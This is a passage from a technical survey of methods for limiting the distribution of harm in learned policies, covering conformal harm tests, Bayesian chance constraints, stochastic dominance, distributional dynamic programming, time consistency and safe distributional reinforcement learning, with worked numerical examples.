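To compute p, the method needs examples of people whom treatment harms, but nobody can observe such harm directly. Jin and Egami instead use a proxy label, "possibly harmed", for treated people who did badly and untreated people who did well. The first group might have done well untreated, and the second might have done badly if treated. Nobody else can be a case of harm, so the label includes every real case, along with many false ones.

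In a randomised experiment that treats half the participants, the version of the method that maximises welfare works as follows:

1. Use one part of the data to estimate each person's chance of a good outcome with and without treatment, and set aside another part for calibration.
2. Rank people by estimated gain divided by estimated worst-case harm, the same score that Scauda and colleagues derive.
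3. Select the calibration people whose labels are most informative.
4. Count the selected people who are possibly harmed and rank at least as high as the new person. Then p = (1 + this count)/(1 + the number selected).
5. Treat the new person if p ≤ α and the estimated gain is positive.

With 999 selected people and α = 0.025, at most 24 possibly harmed people can rank at least as high as the new person, since (1 + 24)/1,000 = 0.025.

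We can see why this works by supposing that the true cases of harm are visible. We then line up the selected people and the new person, with the true cases first, in order of rank, and everyone else behind them. The new person is equally likely to be anywhere in the line, so the chance of being in the first 2.5% is at most 2.5%. A new person whom treatment would harm gets a p-value of 0.025 or less only if they are in one of those places. Replacing the true cases with proxy labels adds people to the count, which can only raise p and make the test stricter. The guarantee holds even if the estimates in step 1 are inaccurate, though poor estimates lead to worse choices about whom to treat.

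Step 3, which Jin and Egami call selective calibration, keeps the test from being stricter than necessary. In a group where 60% of patients recover with treatment and 50% without, the label flags 40% of the treated and 50% of the untreated. The worst-case share harmed is 40%, which matches only the treated patients' share, so the method uses them. In a group where 30% recover with treatment and 20% without, the label flags 70% of the treated and 20% of the untreated. The worst-case share is then 20%, so the method uses the untreated.

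When the data come from ordinary practice instead of an experiment, the analyst must also model who tends to receive treatment. The guarantee then holds only approximately, in large samples, and only if either the treatment model or the outcome model is right. In simulations where both models were wrong, the harm rate could exceed its limit by a moderate amount.

Jin and Egami first tested the method on simulated experiments with 500 to 2,000 participants and a limit of 0.1 on the harm rate. Averaged over 200 runs, the harm rate stayed close to the limit without exceeding it, while three other methods exceeded it by a wide margin. The simulations put one of those three at a disadvantage, because it assumes that a person's two outcomes are not negatively correlated and the simulations made them as negatively correlated as possible.

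They also applied it to an experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which a GPT model tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. A control group had a neutral conversation with the model. Jin and Egami counted the outcome as good if a person's belief score was below 50 afterwards, and set a harm limit of 2.5%. The results for the 667 people in the test set were:

| Policy | People treated | Estimated harm rate | Good outcomes |
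|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.92% | 27.4% |
| Conformal, maximising welfare | 605 | 2.47% | 25.4% |
| Conformal, maximising the number treated | 615 | 2.07% | 25.0% |

The method kept most of the benefit while leaving out fewer than a tenth of the people. However, the harm rates are estimates of a worst-case bound, so the conversations may have harmed nobody. The estimate for treating everyone also has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, so the data do not clearly show that even the bound exceeds 2.5%.

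The method controls only one probability. In the conspiracy study, a conversation that leaves someone's belief at 51 instead of 49 counts as harm, but one that leaves it at 95 instead of 60 does not. If there were a similar test for each size of harm, each set at the level the limit line allows for that size, a policy could keep individual harms under the line by treating only people who pass every test. But Jin and Egami's test covers only yes-or-no outcomes.

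### Groups instead of individuals

The analyst can avoid the unobservable comparison by asking which groups of people with the same recorded characteristics are worse off on average. Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2024), in *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization*, define average conditional risk as the share of the population in groups whose expected outcome is worse under the new policy than under the old one. In their example, one policy gives half the population a gain of 4 and the other half a loss of 2, while another gives everyone a gain of 1. Both have an average gain of 1, but the first has a risk of 0.5 and the second 0.

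Analysts can estimate this risk from data because it depends only on group averages, but its value depends on which characteristics the data include. In the example with two types of patient, treating everyone has a risk of 0.5 if the analyst can tell the types apart and 0 if not. The true share of individuals harmed is between 0.05 and 0.15 either way.

The group averages are uncertain, so Jia and colleagues use a Bayesian model to produce many plausible versions of them. For each group and each possible decision, they calculate the average gain over the old policy and the fraction of versions in which the group loses. The learned policy maximises the total gain while keeping the average probability of loss at or below a limit ε. Both quantities are sums over groups, so the constraint is linear.

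The constraint does not account for the size of a loss. Suppose the population has two equal groups and the old policy treats neither. The estimated gain from treatment is 10 with a standard deviation of 10 in one group, and 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.3 in the other. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the probability of a loss is about 16% in the first group and 0.1% in the second. With ε = 0.05, a policy that must treat all or none of each group treats only the second, which gives up ten-elevenths of the expected gain from treating both.

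In simulations, a limit of around 0.05 nevertheless gave better average outcomes than no limit when data were scarce or noisy, because it stopped the method from acting on gains that were probably noise.

Jia and colleagues applied the method to the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the US military used in the Vietnam War to rate the security of each region from 1 to 5. The system condensed 169 indicators into 20 scores and combined these through a series of decision tables. Commanders consulted the ratings when choosing targets for air strikes. Later research by Dell and Querubin found these strikes largely counterproductive. Jia and colleagues asked whether data available at the time could have produced better tables. They used ratings from late 1969 and measures of safety, economic conditions and civic life from January 1970.

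With ε = 0.1, the learned tables generally rated regions as more secure than the original system did. Higher ratings meant fewer air strikes, so this result agrees with Dell and Querubin's finding. The learned tables also gave more weight to economic and social conditions and, for most outcomes, less to military ones.

The evidence for the new tables is indirect because the original system always gave the same rating to regions with the same scores. The data do not show what a different rating would have done, so the model has to extrapolate, and how far depends on its prior assumptions. In simulations with this problem, assuming that effects vary smoothly between groups led to policies that harmed more groups.

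### Limiting an adverse event

A treatment can also help with one problem and cause another. Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Policy learning under constraint*, maximise a primary outcome, such as tumour shrinkage, while limiting a yes-or-no adverse event:

P(event under the policy) ≤ P(event if nobody is treated) + α

Both sides are rates for the whole population, so we can estimate them from data without knowing which patients the treatment harmed. The method assumes that treatment does not lower the chance of the event for any type of patient. Under the stronger assumption that treatment never prevents the event in any individual, the increase in the event rate equals the share of patients who suffer the event because of the treatment. This stronger assumption must come from medical knowledge rather than from the data.

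The algorithm, PLUC, assigns a penalty to the adverse event and looks for a policy that weighs the expected benefits of treatment against that penalty. It then corrects its estimates of benefit and harm at the policies it has already tried, and searches again. After repeating this for a range of penalties, it discards every policy whose 95% confidence interval for harm extends above the limit. From the rest, it picks the one with the highest lower bound on benefit. If none remain, it recommends treating nobody. The experiments compared 50 candidates without correcting for the number of comparisons, so the chosen policy may be more likely to exceed the limit than the intervals imply.

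On simulated data with α = 0.1, the policies moved closer to the ideal one as the sample grew from 3,000 to 18,000. An earlier method, BR-O, failed to converge in 33 of 50 runs in one setting and sometimes achieved a higher benefit by breaking the limit. In another setting, where the limit was always satisfied, BR-O did better than PLUC.

PLUC and the conformal method each control one probability, and the Bayesian method controls one average probability. When the harm is a single yes-or-no event, its probability is the whole risk profile. But when harms vary in size, one number can't describe the whole profile, so all three methods can miss parts of it.

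### Several kinds of harm

Even with a fixed unit, one run can cause several kinds of harm. Kaplan and Garrick extend the risk curve to a risk surface, which for two kinds of damage is

R(x, y) = P(first damage exceeds x and second damage exceeds y)

One example is a 1,000-mile rail shipment of spent nuclear fuel, using the number of people exposed and the dose they receive. The probability that an accident exposes at least one person to the lowest dose listed is about 12 in a million. The probability that it exposes at least 1,000 people to 1,000 times that dose is about 2.6 in a million.

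The surface contains information that separate curves do not. Suppose a robot causes an injury with a cost of 10 in 10% of runs and property damage with a cost of 10 in 10% of runs:

| | Always together | Never together |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of injury | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability of property damage | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability of both | 0.10 | 0 |
| Probability of at least one | 0.10 | 0.20 |
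| Total cost | 20 with probability 0.10 | 10 with probability 0.20 |

A limit on the surface restricts harms that occur together. It therefore favours the robot whose harms never occur together, even though something goes wrong on twice as many of its runs.

**Separate limits** give each kind of harm its own limit line or benchmark. They control the distribution of each kind without anyone having to decide how much property damage is as bad as an injury. However, they can't distinguish the two robots in the table. They suit harms that fall on different people or use up different resources, and they need not reduce performance much. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) found that separate limits on three kinds of collision in simulated driving did as well as or better than one limit on their sum.

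A **weighted sum** with fixed weights combines the harms into a single cost, so any limit on a scalar profile can be applied. The sum reflects whether harms coincide, but it depends on the weights and lets the policy exchange one kind of harm for another. With equal weights, a robot that causes 20 units of injury in 10% of runs and no property damage has the same profile as the robot whose harms always coincide.

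The designer can require the policy's weighted sum of harms to dominate the benchmark's for every choice of non-negative weights. This condition, called positive linear dominance, constrains the distribution of harm under each weighting. One weighting counts only injuries, so a policy cannot offset worse injuries by reducing other kinds of harm.

The robot whose harms never coincide has second-order dominance over the one whose harms always coincide, whatever the weights. If the two harms have weighted costs a and b, the first robot's expected excess over a level η ≥ 0 is 0.1 × [(a − η)+ + (b − η)+]. The second robot's is 0.1 × (a + b − η)+, which is always at least as large.

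### Judges whom no weighting represents

Some reasonable judges would still object to that verdict. Suppose each harm puts a machine out of action for ten days, and two crews can make both repairs at the same time. The time lost is the larger of the two harms rather than their sum. The robot whose harms always coincide loses an average of one day per run, and the other loses two.

The larger of two harms is an increasing convex function of both, but no weighted sum can represent it. A stricter form of dominance requires the expected value of every increasing convex function of the harms to be no higher than the benchmark's. Under it, neither robot dominates the other, because the repair manager prefers the robot whose harms coincide and anyone who minds large totals prefers the other.

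The stricter condition is easier to compute. *Models and Formulations for Multivariate Dominance Constrained Stochastic Programs* (2010) shows that a version of multivariate dominance based on expected utility needs only linear constraints at second order and mixed-integer constraints at first order. It reports that no efficient algorithm was known for second-order positive linear dominance. The linear version was practical enough to test on budget allocation and on radiation treatment for organs that move.

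The linear constraints match each of the new policy's scenarios with a mix of the benchmark's scenarios, and must use every benchmark scenario exactly as often as it occurs. The new policy dominates if, under some matching, each of its harms in every scenario is no greater than the average of that harm in the matched mix. If the robot whose harms always coincide is the benchmark, the other robot fails this test. Matching its injury runs would use all of the benchmark's accidents, which occur in 10% of runs, and leave none for its property-damage runs.

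One-dimensional second-order dominance needs only the functions (C − η)+, but *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012) points out that no comparably simple family generates all the functions needed for several outcomes. It therefore lets the designer choose the family for sequential decisions. With two harms, a designer could include the expected excess of each harm, of their total and of the larger one. The policy then controls only those distributions, with no guarantee for other combinations of the harms.

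## Planning over time when the whole distribution matters

The harm in an episode builds up over many steps, but a policy chooses its actions one at a time. When the goal is an expected total, a planner can split the problem into single steps and solve them separately. This method fails for most limits on the distribution of the total, unless the policy keeps track of the harm so far.

### Why expected totals are easy

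Dynamic programming works backwards. It finds the best action in each state at the last step, then uses those results to find the best action at the step before, and so on to the start. Achab and Neu (2021), in *Robustness and risk management via distributional dynamic programming*, set out the underlying Bellman equation. For a task with a fixed number of steps, and with the step number included in the state, it is:

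V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

V(s) is the highest expected reward still to come from state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′. With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, the planner evaluates 20,000 combinations of state, action and step. Comparing every possible sequence of 20 actions would require evaluating 10²⁰ sequences.

A limit on expected cost changes planning little. The planner scores each step as r − λ × cost, where r is the reward and λ is the penalty per unit of cost, and adjusts λ until the limit holds. Costs from earlier steps lower the score of every remaining option by the same amount, so they don't affect which option is best.

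### Why the past matters for a tail limit

Suppose a delivery robot's run has two steps. The first step causes 0 or 5 units of harm with equal probability, whatever the robot does. At the second step, the robot can choose a safe action, which earns no reward and causes 1 unit of harm, or a fast action, which earns a reward of 1 and causes 0 or 5 units of harm with equal probability. The probability that total harm reaches 10 must be at most 0.1.

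If the robot ignores the first cost and acts fast with probability q, the total reaches 10 with probability 0.5 × q × 0.5 = 0.25q. The limit allows q = 0.4, for an expected reward of 0.4. But acting fast cannot bring the total to 10 if the first cost was 0, so a robot that remembers the first cost can always act fast in that case and be cautious only in the other.

| | Ignores the first cost | Uses the first cost |
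|---|---|---|
| Acts fast after a first cost of 0 | 40% | 100% |
| Acts fast after a first cost of 5 | 40% | 40% |
| Expected reward | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Probability of a total of 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability of a total of 5 or more | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Mean total cost | 4.1 | 4.55 |

The better-informed policy earns more partly by causing more moderate harm, which this limit does not restrict.

Under a limit on the mean, remembering the first cost would not have helped. Acting fast scores 1 − 2.5λ and acting safely scores −λ, so acting fast is better whenever λ is below 2/3, regardless of the first cost.

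The planner can fix this by including the accumulated cost in the state. The final state then shows whether the total reached 10, and the planner can charge a penalty μ if it did. The fast action is worth 1 after a first cost of 0 and 1 − μ/2 after a first cost of 5. Ordinary dynamic programming works again, but it does not quite solve the constrained problem. If μ is below 2, the robot always acts fast and the total reaches 10 in 25% of runs. If μ is above 2, the robot never acts fast after a cost of 5 and earns only 0.5. At μ = 2, the two actions tie after a cost of 5, and only the limit determines the 40%.

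Planning over the larger state space can take a lot of computation. If each of 100 steps adds a whole number from 0 to 5 to the accumulated harm, the total has 501 possible values. Tracking three such harms separately multiplies the number of states by about 126 million.

### Dynamic programming with whole distributions

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, turn this idea into a general method. They work with rewards, but the method applies equally to costs. Each augmented state is a pair (s, c) of an ordinary state and an accumulated cost, which they call the stock. After a step with cost k, the stock becomes:

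c′ = (c + k)/γ

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes a cost t steps ahead count γᵗ times as much as a cost now. Dividing by γ keeps past costs on the same scale as future ones. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) extends the approach to other ways of discounting.

If the designer sets the starting stock to −η, the stock plus the costs to come ends above zero exactly when the total cost exceeds η. A single policy can therefore serve many limits, with the starting stock indicating which one applies.

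Ordinary dynamic programming stores one number for each state. The distributional version stores the whole distribution of the cost still to come, G(s, c). The distributional Bellman operator updates a guess at these distributions for a given policy, replacing the guess for (s, c) with the distribution of

k + γG(s′, c′)

where k is the cost of the next step and (s′, c′) is the augmented state that follows. For the robot that uses its first cost, the cost to come after a first cost of 0 is 0 or 5 with equal chance. After a first cost of 5, it is 0 with probability 0.2, 1 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.2. Applying the operator at the start gives the full profile of the total: 0 with probability 0.25, 5 with probability 0.35, 6 with probability 0.30 and 10 with probability 0.10.

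In larger problems, these distributions soon become too large to handle. Achab and Neu explain that each update can multiply the number of possible values by the number of state–action pairs, so practical algorithms compress the result to a fixed number of values.

To find a good policy, the designer supplies a functional K, a rule that gives each distribution a score, with higher scores for better distributions. Distributional value iteration then works as follows:

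1. Start with any guess at the distribution of cost to come in each augmented state.
2. For each augmented state and action, work out the distribution that the next step and the current guess imply.
3. Add the stock, score the result with K, and keep the distribution for the best action.
4. Repeat from step 2.

For a task with n steps, the policy is optimal after n rounds. For an endless discounted task, the bound on the shortfall in score after n rounds shrinks in proportion to γⁿ.

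### What the functional must satisfy

These guarantees depend on three properties of K.

**Indifference to mixtures** requires that if one set of distributions scores at least as well as another from every starting state, it also does so when the starting state is random. CVaR violates this condition, which is why adding idle days reversed its ranking of the steady and erratic robots.

**Indifference to the discount.** Multiplying all outcomes by γ must not reverse a ranking.

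**Lipschitz continuity** means that the score changes at most in proportion to the change in the distribution, measured by the average gap between quantiles. The method needs this property only for tasks that never end.

Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that the first two properties are both necessary and sufficient when the number of steps is fixed. For endless tasks, they show that the first two are not enough, but leave open whether the third is necessary. In their counterexample, an agent can collect a reward now or wait, and the goal is to maximise the probability of ever collecting anything. Waiting one more step does not lower that probability if the agent will collect the reward afterwards, so the planner can rate waiting as optimal in every round and produce a policy that never collects the reward.

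| Goal for the total cost | Fixed number of steps | Endless, discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest mean | yes | yes |
| Lowest expected excess over a level | yes | yes |
| Lowest CVaR, by searching over levels | yes | yes |
| Lowest probability of exceeding a level | yes | no guarantee |
| Lowest expected squared distance from a target | yes | no guarantee |
| Closest match to a whole target distribution | no | no |

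This affects the choice between a limit line and second-order dominance. A limit line restricts probabilities, which jump when a cost crosses a level, whereas second-order dominance restricts expected excesses, which change smoothly enough for the theory to cover endless tasks too.

CVaR fails the mixture test, but it is in the table because Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula turns it into a search over expected excesses. For each level c, the planner finds the policy with the lowest expected excess, E(C − c)+, then chooses the level that gives the lowest CVaR. Bäuerle and Ott introduced this approach in 2011. If the policy found at each level is within ε of the best for that level, and the search uses a grid with spacing ε, the CVaR is within 4ε of the best possible.

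The aim in the last row differs from safety because a policy that is safer than the target also counts as a poor match. *Markov Decision Processes of the Third Kind* (2026) pursues this aim by adjusting the policy directly.

If the planner does not track the accumulated cost, dynamic programming can optimise only expected values of linear or exponential functions of the total cost. The exponential works because e^(past + future) = e^past × e^future, so past costs multiply every option's score by the same factor.

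Ávila Pires and colleagues handle constraints only in part. If some policy never exceeds a limit, minimising the expected excess will find one, because it is zero only for such policies. The method can also trade excess harm against reward using a fixed penalty weight. They leave a theory of true constraints as an open problem. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* addresses the problem in practice with a neural-network method that adjusts the penalty weight during training.

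### What the experiments showed

Ávila Pires and colleagues tested a neural-network version, called DηN, on 4×4 grids. In one grid, the agent could repeatedly gain 2 in one corner or lose 1 in another, and the starting stock set the total it should aim for. For targets between −8 and 7, its average error over 30 training runs was at most 0.15.

Another grid had a safe exit worth 1 and a risky exit worth 3, with a possible loss of 2 on the way to the risky one. The same trained agent took the safe exit when it had to maximise its average outcome over a small worst-case fraction, and took the risky exit more often as that fraction grew. It sometimes reached neither exit, because estimation errors could make all actions look equally good and the agent then moved at random. Dividing the stock by γ at each step then made its target even harder to reach.

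A third test asked the agent to leave the grid quickly without losing more than a set allowance. The shortest route took three steps and lost about 5.98. The agent took 3.4 steps on average with an allowance of 7, and 4.9 with an allowance of 6. When the penalty for exceeding the allowance was raised from 50 to 500, these averages rose to 6.0 and 6.5 steps, although the change should hardly affect an accurate planner. The averages probably rose because the penalty multiplies small errors in the estimated distribution. An agent with a tight limit on rare harm would face the same problem, and the errors could make it less cautious than it should be.

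In Pong, the agent aimed for particular score differences instead of the highest possible one. For targets from −4 to 2, its average error was below 0.3. For a target of 4, it reached only 2.3, probably because it had seen too few games with such scores. The training used stock editing, in which the researchers relabeled recorded play with many other accumulated scores and trained on those as well. This works because the game's physics do not depend on the score so far. The researchers could not reproduce the results without stock editing.

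They also had to shorten each game from 30 minutes to 25 seconds. With their discount factor of 0.997 per step, a point scored after 25 seconds counts as 0.32 of a point, and one scored after a minute counts as 0.07. Such discounting would be dangerous in a safety limit because a serious accident late in an episode would barely count.

These tests show that one agent can produce many different distributions, but none of them limited the probability of harm, so they did not test whether the agent can keep to a limit line.

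### Haskell and Jain's linear programme

For a known model with finitely many states and actions, a designer can impose dominance directly. Haskell and Jain, in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, do this for a policy that runs indefinitely. Their variable is the occupation measure x(s, a), the long-run fraction of steps on which the system is in state s and the policy takes action a. With k(s, a) for the cost of a step and Y for the benchmark, the cost version of their problem is:

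maximise Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to:

- Σₐ x(j, a) = Σ P(j | s, a) x(s, a) for every state j, so that the system enters each state as often as it leaves.
- The fractions x(s, a) are non-negative and add up to 1.
- Σ x(s, a) (k(s, a) − η)+ ≤ E(Y − η)+ for every possible benchmark cost η.

The last line is the second-order dominance constraint. Everything is linear in x, so ordinary software can solve the problem. The policy then takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s.

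Every linear programme has a dual, a companion problem whose variables are prices for the constraints. In Haskell and Jain's original version, which uses rewards instead of costs, the prices for the dominance constraints form an increasing concave function u. The policy acts as if a step with performance z earned r + u(z) instead of r. For costs, the equivalent is an increasing convex disutility v, and the optimal policy satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation with an extra term:

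g + h(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) − v(k(s, a)) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) }

Here g is the long-run average of reward minus disutility, and h(s) measures how much better or worse it is to start from state s. At the optimum, the policy's average disutility equals the benchmark's. This is the sequential counterpart of Dentcheva and Ruszczyński's result that dominance constraints generate a disutility function. It does not need the Slater condition, because duality for finite linear programmes holds even when no policy satisfies the constraints with strict inequality.

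However, the constraint limits the long-run distribution of single-step costs, not of episode totals. In the delivery robot's task, no single step ever costs 10, so a limit on how often a step costs 10 would let the robot act fast every time, and the total would reach 10 in a quarter of runs. Haskell and Jain say their discounted version concerns the distribution of the discounted total, but its constraint also adds up the excesses of individual steps.

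The linear programme can handle episode totals if the state includes the cost accumulated so far. *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria* (2016) uses occupation measures on a state of this kind to recover the distribution of the total cost. For the delivery robot, let x₀ be the probability that the first cost is 0 and the robot then acts fast, and let x₅ be the same probability for a first cost of 5. Neither can exceed 0.5. The programme maximises x₀ + x₅ subject to 0.5x₅ ≤ 0.1, which gives x₀ = 0.5, x₅ = 0.2 and the reward of 0.7 found earlier.

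If costs can take any value, the planner must round them. Rounding every step's cost up keeps the limit valid, but rounding to multiples of 0.1 over 100 steps can overstate the total by almost 10.

### A plan that looks wrong halfway

The delivery robot's best policy meets its 10% limit at the start of a run. But if the first step causes a harm of 5, the robot acts fast 40% of the time and has a 20% chance of reaching a total harm of 10. An operator who applied the same limit then would reject the plan. The 10% risk at the start was an average over two situations, one with a risk of 20% and the other with none.

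A decision rule is time consistent if a plan that is best at the start remains best at every later stage. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) describes a severe failure of this property, in which a decision maker can rank one option as riskier today while knowing that the other will rank as riskier tomorrow, whatever happens. Such reversals rule out ordinary dynamic programming, which assumes that the best plan contains the best continuation from each later stage.

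Gagne and Dayan (2021) give an example with CVaR in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*. If cost is defined as 2 minus the payoff, a run goes well with probability 0.9 and has a cost of 0. Otherwise the robot gets stuck and must choose between a cost of 2 and a gamble with a cost of 1 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1.

| Average cost of the worst 10% | Accept | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Judged at the start | 2 | 1.3 |
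| Judged once the robot is stuck | 2 | 4 |

At the start, the worst 10% of runs are exactly those in which the robot gets stuck, so the gamble's good outcomes count as well as its bad one. Once the robot is stuck, only the bad outcome counts.

The operator can keep the original plan by changing the risk level as events unfold. In this example, the level would go from the worst 10% of outcomes at the start to all outcomes once the robot is stuck. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes earlier work that breaks CVaR down over time in this way. For the delivery robot, the 10% allowance becomes 20% after a first cost of 5 and zero after a first cost of 0. Equivalently, the operator can keep the penalty of 2 for reaching a total cost of 10. Acting fast and acting safely then still tie after a first cost of 5, so the original plan remains optimal. The expected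 disutility of accumulated cost is always consistent in this sense, provided the disutility function stays the same.

An agent that commits to its original plan can behave in ways that look reckless. Gagne and Dayan simulated an agent on a grid above a lava pit. It could head right for a reward or left to quit at a small loss, and moving right was twice as likely as moving left to make it slip down towards the lava. The agent chose its actions by the average of the worst 18% of outcomes. When it committed to its original plan, it kept heading for the reward even on the row next to the lava, although it would have quit if it had started there. When it applied the measure afresh in every square, it set out for the reward but turned back after slipping.

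A limit at a single level, such as 10, also stops discouraging harm once the total reaches that level, because additional harm does not change the probability of reaching it. Adding limits at higher levels discourages further harm, but only up to the highest one. A limit on expected excess works better because every further unit of harm adds to the excess.

**Nesting the risk measure.** The alternative is to apply a risk measure ρ at every step to the current cost plus the risk score of everything after it:

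ρ(C₁ + ρ(C₂ + ρ(C₃ + …)))

Dynamic programming works here because each later stage contributes a single number, but caution compounds from one stage to the next. Gagne and Dayan add to their example an unlikely accident with a cost of 7. It happens only if the robot gets stuck and three further events follow, each with probability 0.1, so its overall probability is 1 in 10,000. At every stage, the branch leading to the accident makes up the worst 10% of what can happen next, so the nested score for setting out is 7. The robot therefore abandons the job at the start for a certain cost of 6, although setting out has a mean cost of about 0.2.

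Nested scores also depend on when information arrives. Suppose a robot causes a cost of 10 in 1% of runs, without warning. The average cost of its worst 10% of runs is 1. Now suppose a warning light comes on in 10% of runs, and a tenth of those end in the same accident. The distribution of cost is identical, but the nested score is 10, so a limit on a nested score is not a limit on the risk profile. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that almost all the risk measures that restore dynamic programming in this way depend on more than the distribution of the total cost.

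The nested limit may not be stricter than the ordinary limit. Suppose 90% of runs go to a site where a cost of 10 occurs with probability 0.05, and the other 10% go to a site where the cost is always 5. The average of the worst 10% is 5 at each site, so the nested score is 5. But the worst 10% of all runs includes 4.5% that cost 10 and 5.5% that cost 5, so the ordinary score is 7.25.

No choice of nested measures fully removes this conflict. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, recall that among coherent risk measures that depend only on the distribution, only the mean and the maximum can be split into steps of the same kind. Nesting also does not guarantee that every optimal plan is consistent over time. *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (2018) gives an example in which the score depends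 only on the worst branch, so a plan can waste money in a milder branch and still be optimal. Solving each branch separately avoids the waste.

Shapiro and Li also show that consistency depends on which risk measures the planner uses at later stages. Under mild conditions, they can construct these measures so that a given policy is consistent, as long as no other policy is uniformly better. Consistency alone is therefore weak evidence that a policy is safe.

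The choice between committing and reassessing depends partly on who bears the harm. A company that pays for all of a robot's accidents can reasonably commit to the plan with the best profile over whole runs. After a bad first step, a patient who may refuse treatment at any stage has less reason to accept a 20% risk on the grounds that patients whose first step went well face none. Applying the 10% limit again after the first step would protect that patient, but in the delivery robot's case it would reduce the expected reward from 0.7 to 0.6.

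## Learning algorithms that model the cost distribution

A planner that knows how likely each outcome is can calculate a policy's cost distribution, but a robot that learns by trial and error has to estimate it from its own runs. Many methods do this with a distributional critic, a neural network that takes the current state and predicts the whole distribution of future cost, rather than only the average as an ordinary critic does. Most of these methods then limit a single number computed from this distribution.

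### Learning quantiles from samples

A common type of critic represents the cost distribution by M equally likely values. Each value estimates the cost quantile at one level, usually the midpoint of one of M equal probability intervals. With M = 5, the levels are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

Quantile regression trains each estimate separately. For a level τ, an estimate θ and an observed cost z, the loss is:

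- τ × (z − θ) if z is at least θ
- (1 − τ) × (θ − z) if z is below θ

At τ = 0.95, each observed cost above the estimate θ raises it with weight 0.95, and each cost below θ lowers it with weight 0.05. These upward and downward adjustments balance when 95% of costs are below θ, so θ is the 95% quantile.

Episode totals arrive slowly and vary a great deal, so the critic usually learns from a target distribution instead. The target is the cost of the next step plus the critic's own prediction for the state that follows. For example, the delivery robot's first step costs 0 or 5 with equal probability. If it costs 5 and the critic predicts five equally likely values for the remaining cost, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 5, then the targets for the total are 5, 6, 6, 6 and 10.

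If the current estimate of the 95% quantile is 8, the target of 10 pushes it up by 0.95 and the other four push it down by 0.05 each, a net push of 0.75 upwards. After a first cost of 0, the total cannot exceed 5, so all five targets push the estimate down, a net push of 0.25 downwards. The upward pushes outweigh the downward ones until the estimate reaches 10, the correct value.

The number of values determines which harms the critic can represent. A critic with 20 values captures policy A's 10% chance of a cost of 10 exactly, by setting two of them to 10. It misses policy B's 1% chance of a cost of 100 because its highest level is 0.975, so all 20 values are zero and it predicts no harm. The critic needs more than 50 values to represent B's accidents. An implicit quantile network takes the level as an input and trains on randomly drawn levels, but only 1% of draws fall above 0.99, where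 B's accidents appear.

### A barrier in front of the limit

Zhang and Weng (2021), in *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, built an early constrained method, SDPO, on implicit quantile networks. It learns the distribution of the reward and of each cost. For each cost, the designer chooses a limit d and a differentiable summary ρ of the distribution, such as the mean, the variance or CVaR. The policy then maximises:

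expected reward + ln(d − ρ)/η

The logarithm falls without bound as ρ approaches d, so it acts as a barrier. A larger η confines the barrier's effect to values of ρ closer to d. In the policy update, harm has a weight of 1/(η(d − ρ)), so shrinking the margin d − ρ from 10 to 1 makes the weight ten times as large. The method needs a starting policy that already meets the limit, such as standing still.

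On random decision problems with 1,000 states, SDPO met limits on CVaR and on variance, and converged faster than methods that use Lagrange multipliers. Zhang and Weng also tested it on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move to goals among hazards. SDPO learned faster or got higher reward there than the same barrier method without distributional critics. These runs show that the critics improve learning, but they limited only mean costs, so they don't show whether the method controls the tail of the cost distribution.

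SDPO also calculates CVaR in a way that can understate risk. It computes the CVaR for each starting state and then averages the results, which Zhang and Weng describe as the more conservative choice. Suppose 90% of runs start in an empty room and cost nothing, while 10% start in a crowded room and cost 10. The CVaR for the worst 10% of all runs is 10. Computed separately, it is 0 for the empty room and 10 for the crowded one, so the average weighted by how often runs start in each room is 1. The argument that this is conservative applies to a cost averaged across starting states, but a real run has only one starting state.

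This error seems to matter in practice. In *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2024) tested WCSAC-Dist, another method that averages risk over states. It earned the highest rewards on their navigation tasks but broke the limits, and they attribute this to the averaging.

### Dominance as a tie-breaker

*Stochastically Dominant Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Lyskawinski and colleagues, 2019) uses the return distribution to choose between actions that tie for the highest expected return. The agent represents each action's distribution as a set of equally likely returns. It picks the tied action whose distribution has second-order stochastic dominance over the others, or picks at random if none does. The method has no separate cost or limit, so the agent always chooses an action with a clearly higher expected return,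 however dangerous it is.

They tested the rule on a walk beside a cliff with two routes of equal expected return, one with fixed rewards and the other with slightly random ones. Over 50 trials, agents using the dominance rule took the predictable route on average. They also fell off the cliff less often during training than agents that chose by the average of the worst 5%, 25% or 45% of outcomes. However, the rule only guided exploration, while the policy being trained maximised expected return. Cen and colleagues add that the approach needs extra computation and does not produce an explicit policy.

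*A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) puts the distribution of rewards into the objective. The method ranks each batch of episodes by reward and can give the worst ones more weight in the policy update. With this pessimistic weighting, agents on Safety Gym earned more reward at the same permitted cost, though the limit still applied to the mean cost.

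### Several constraints at once

*Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) addresses two practical problems, biased critics and conflicting limits, with an algorithm called safe distributional actor-critic (SDAC).

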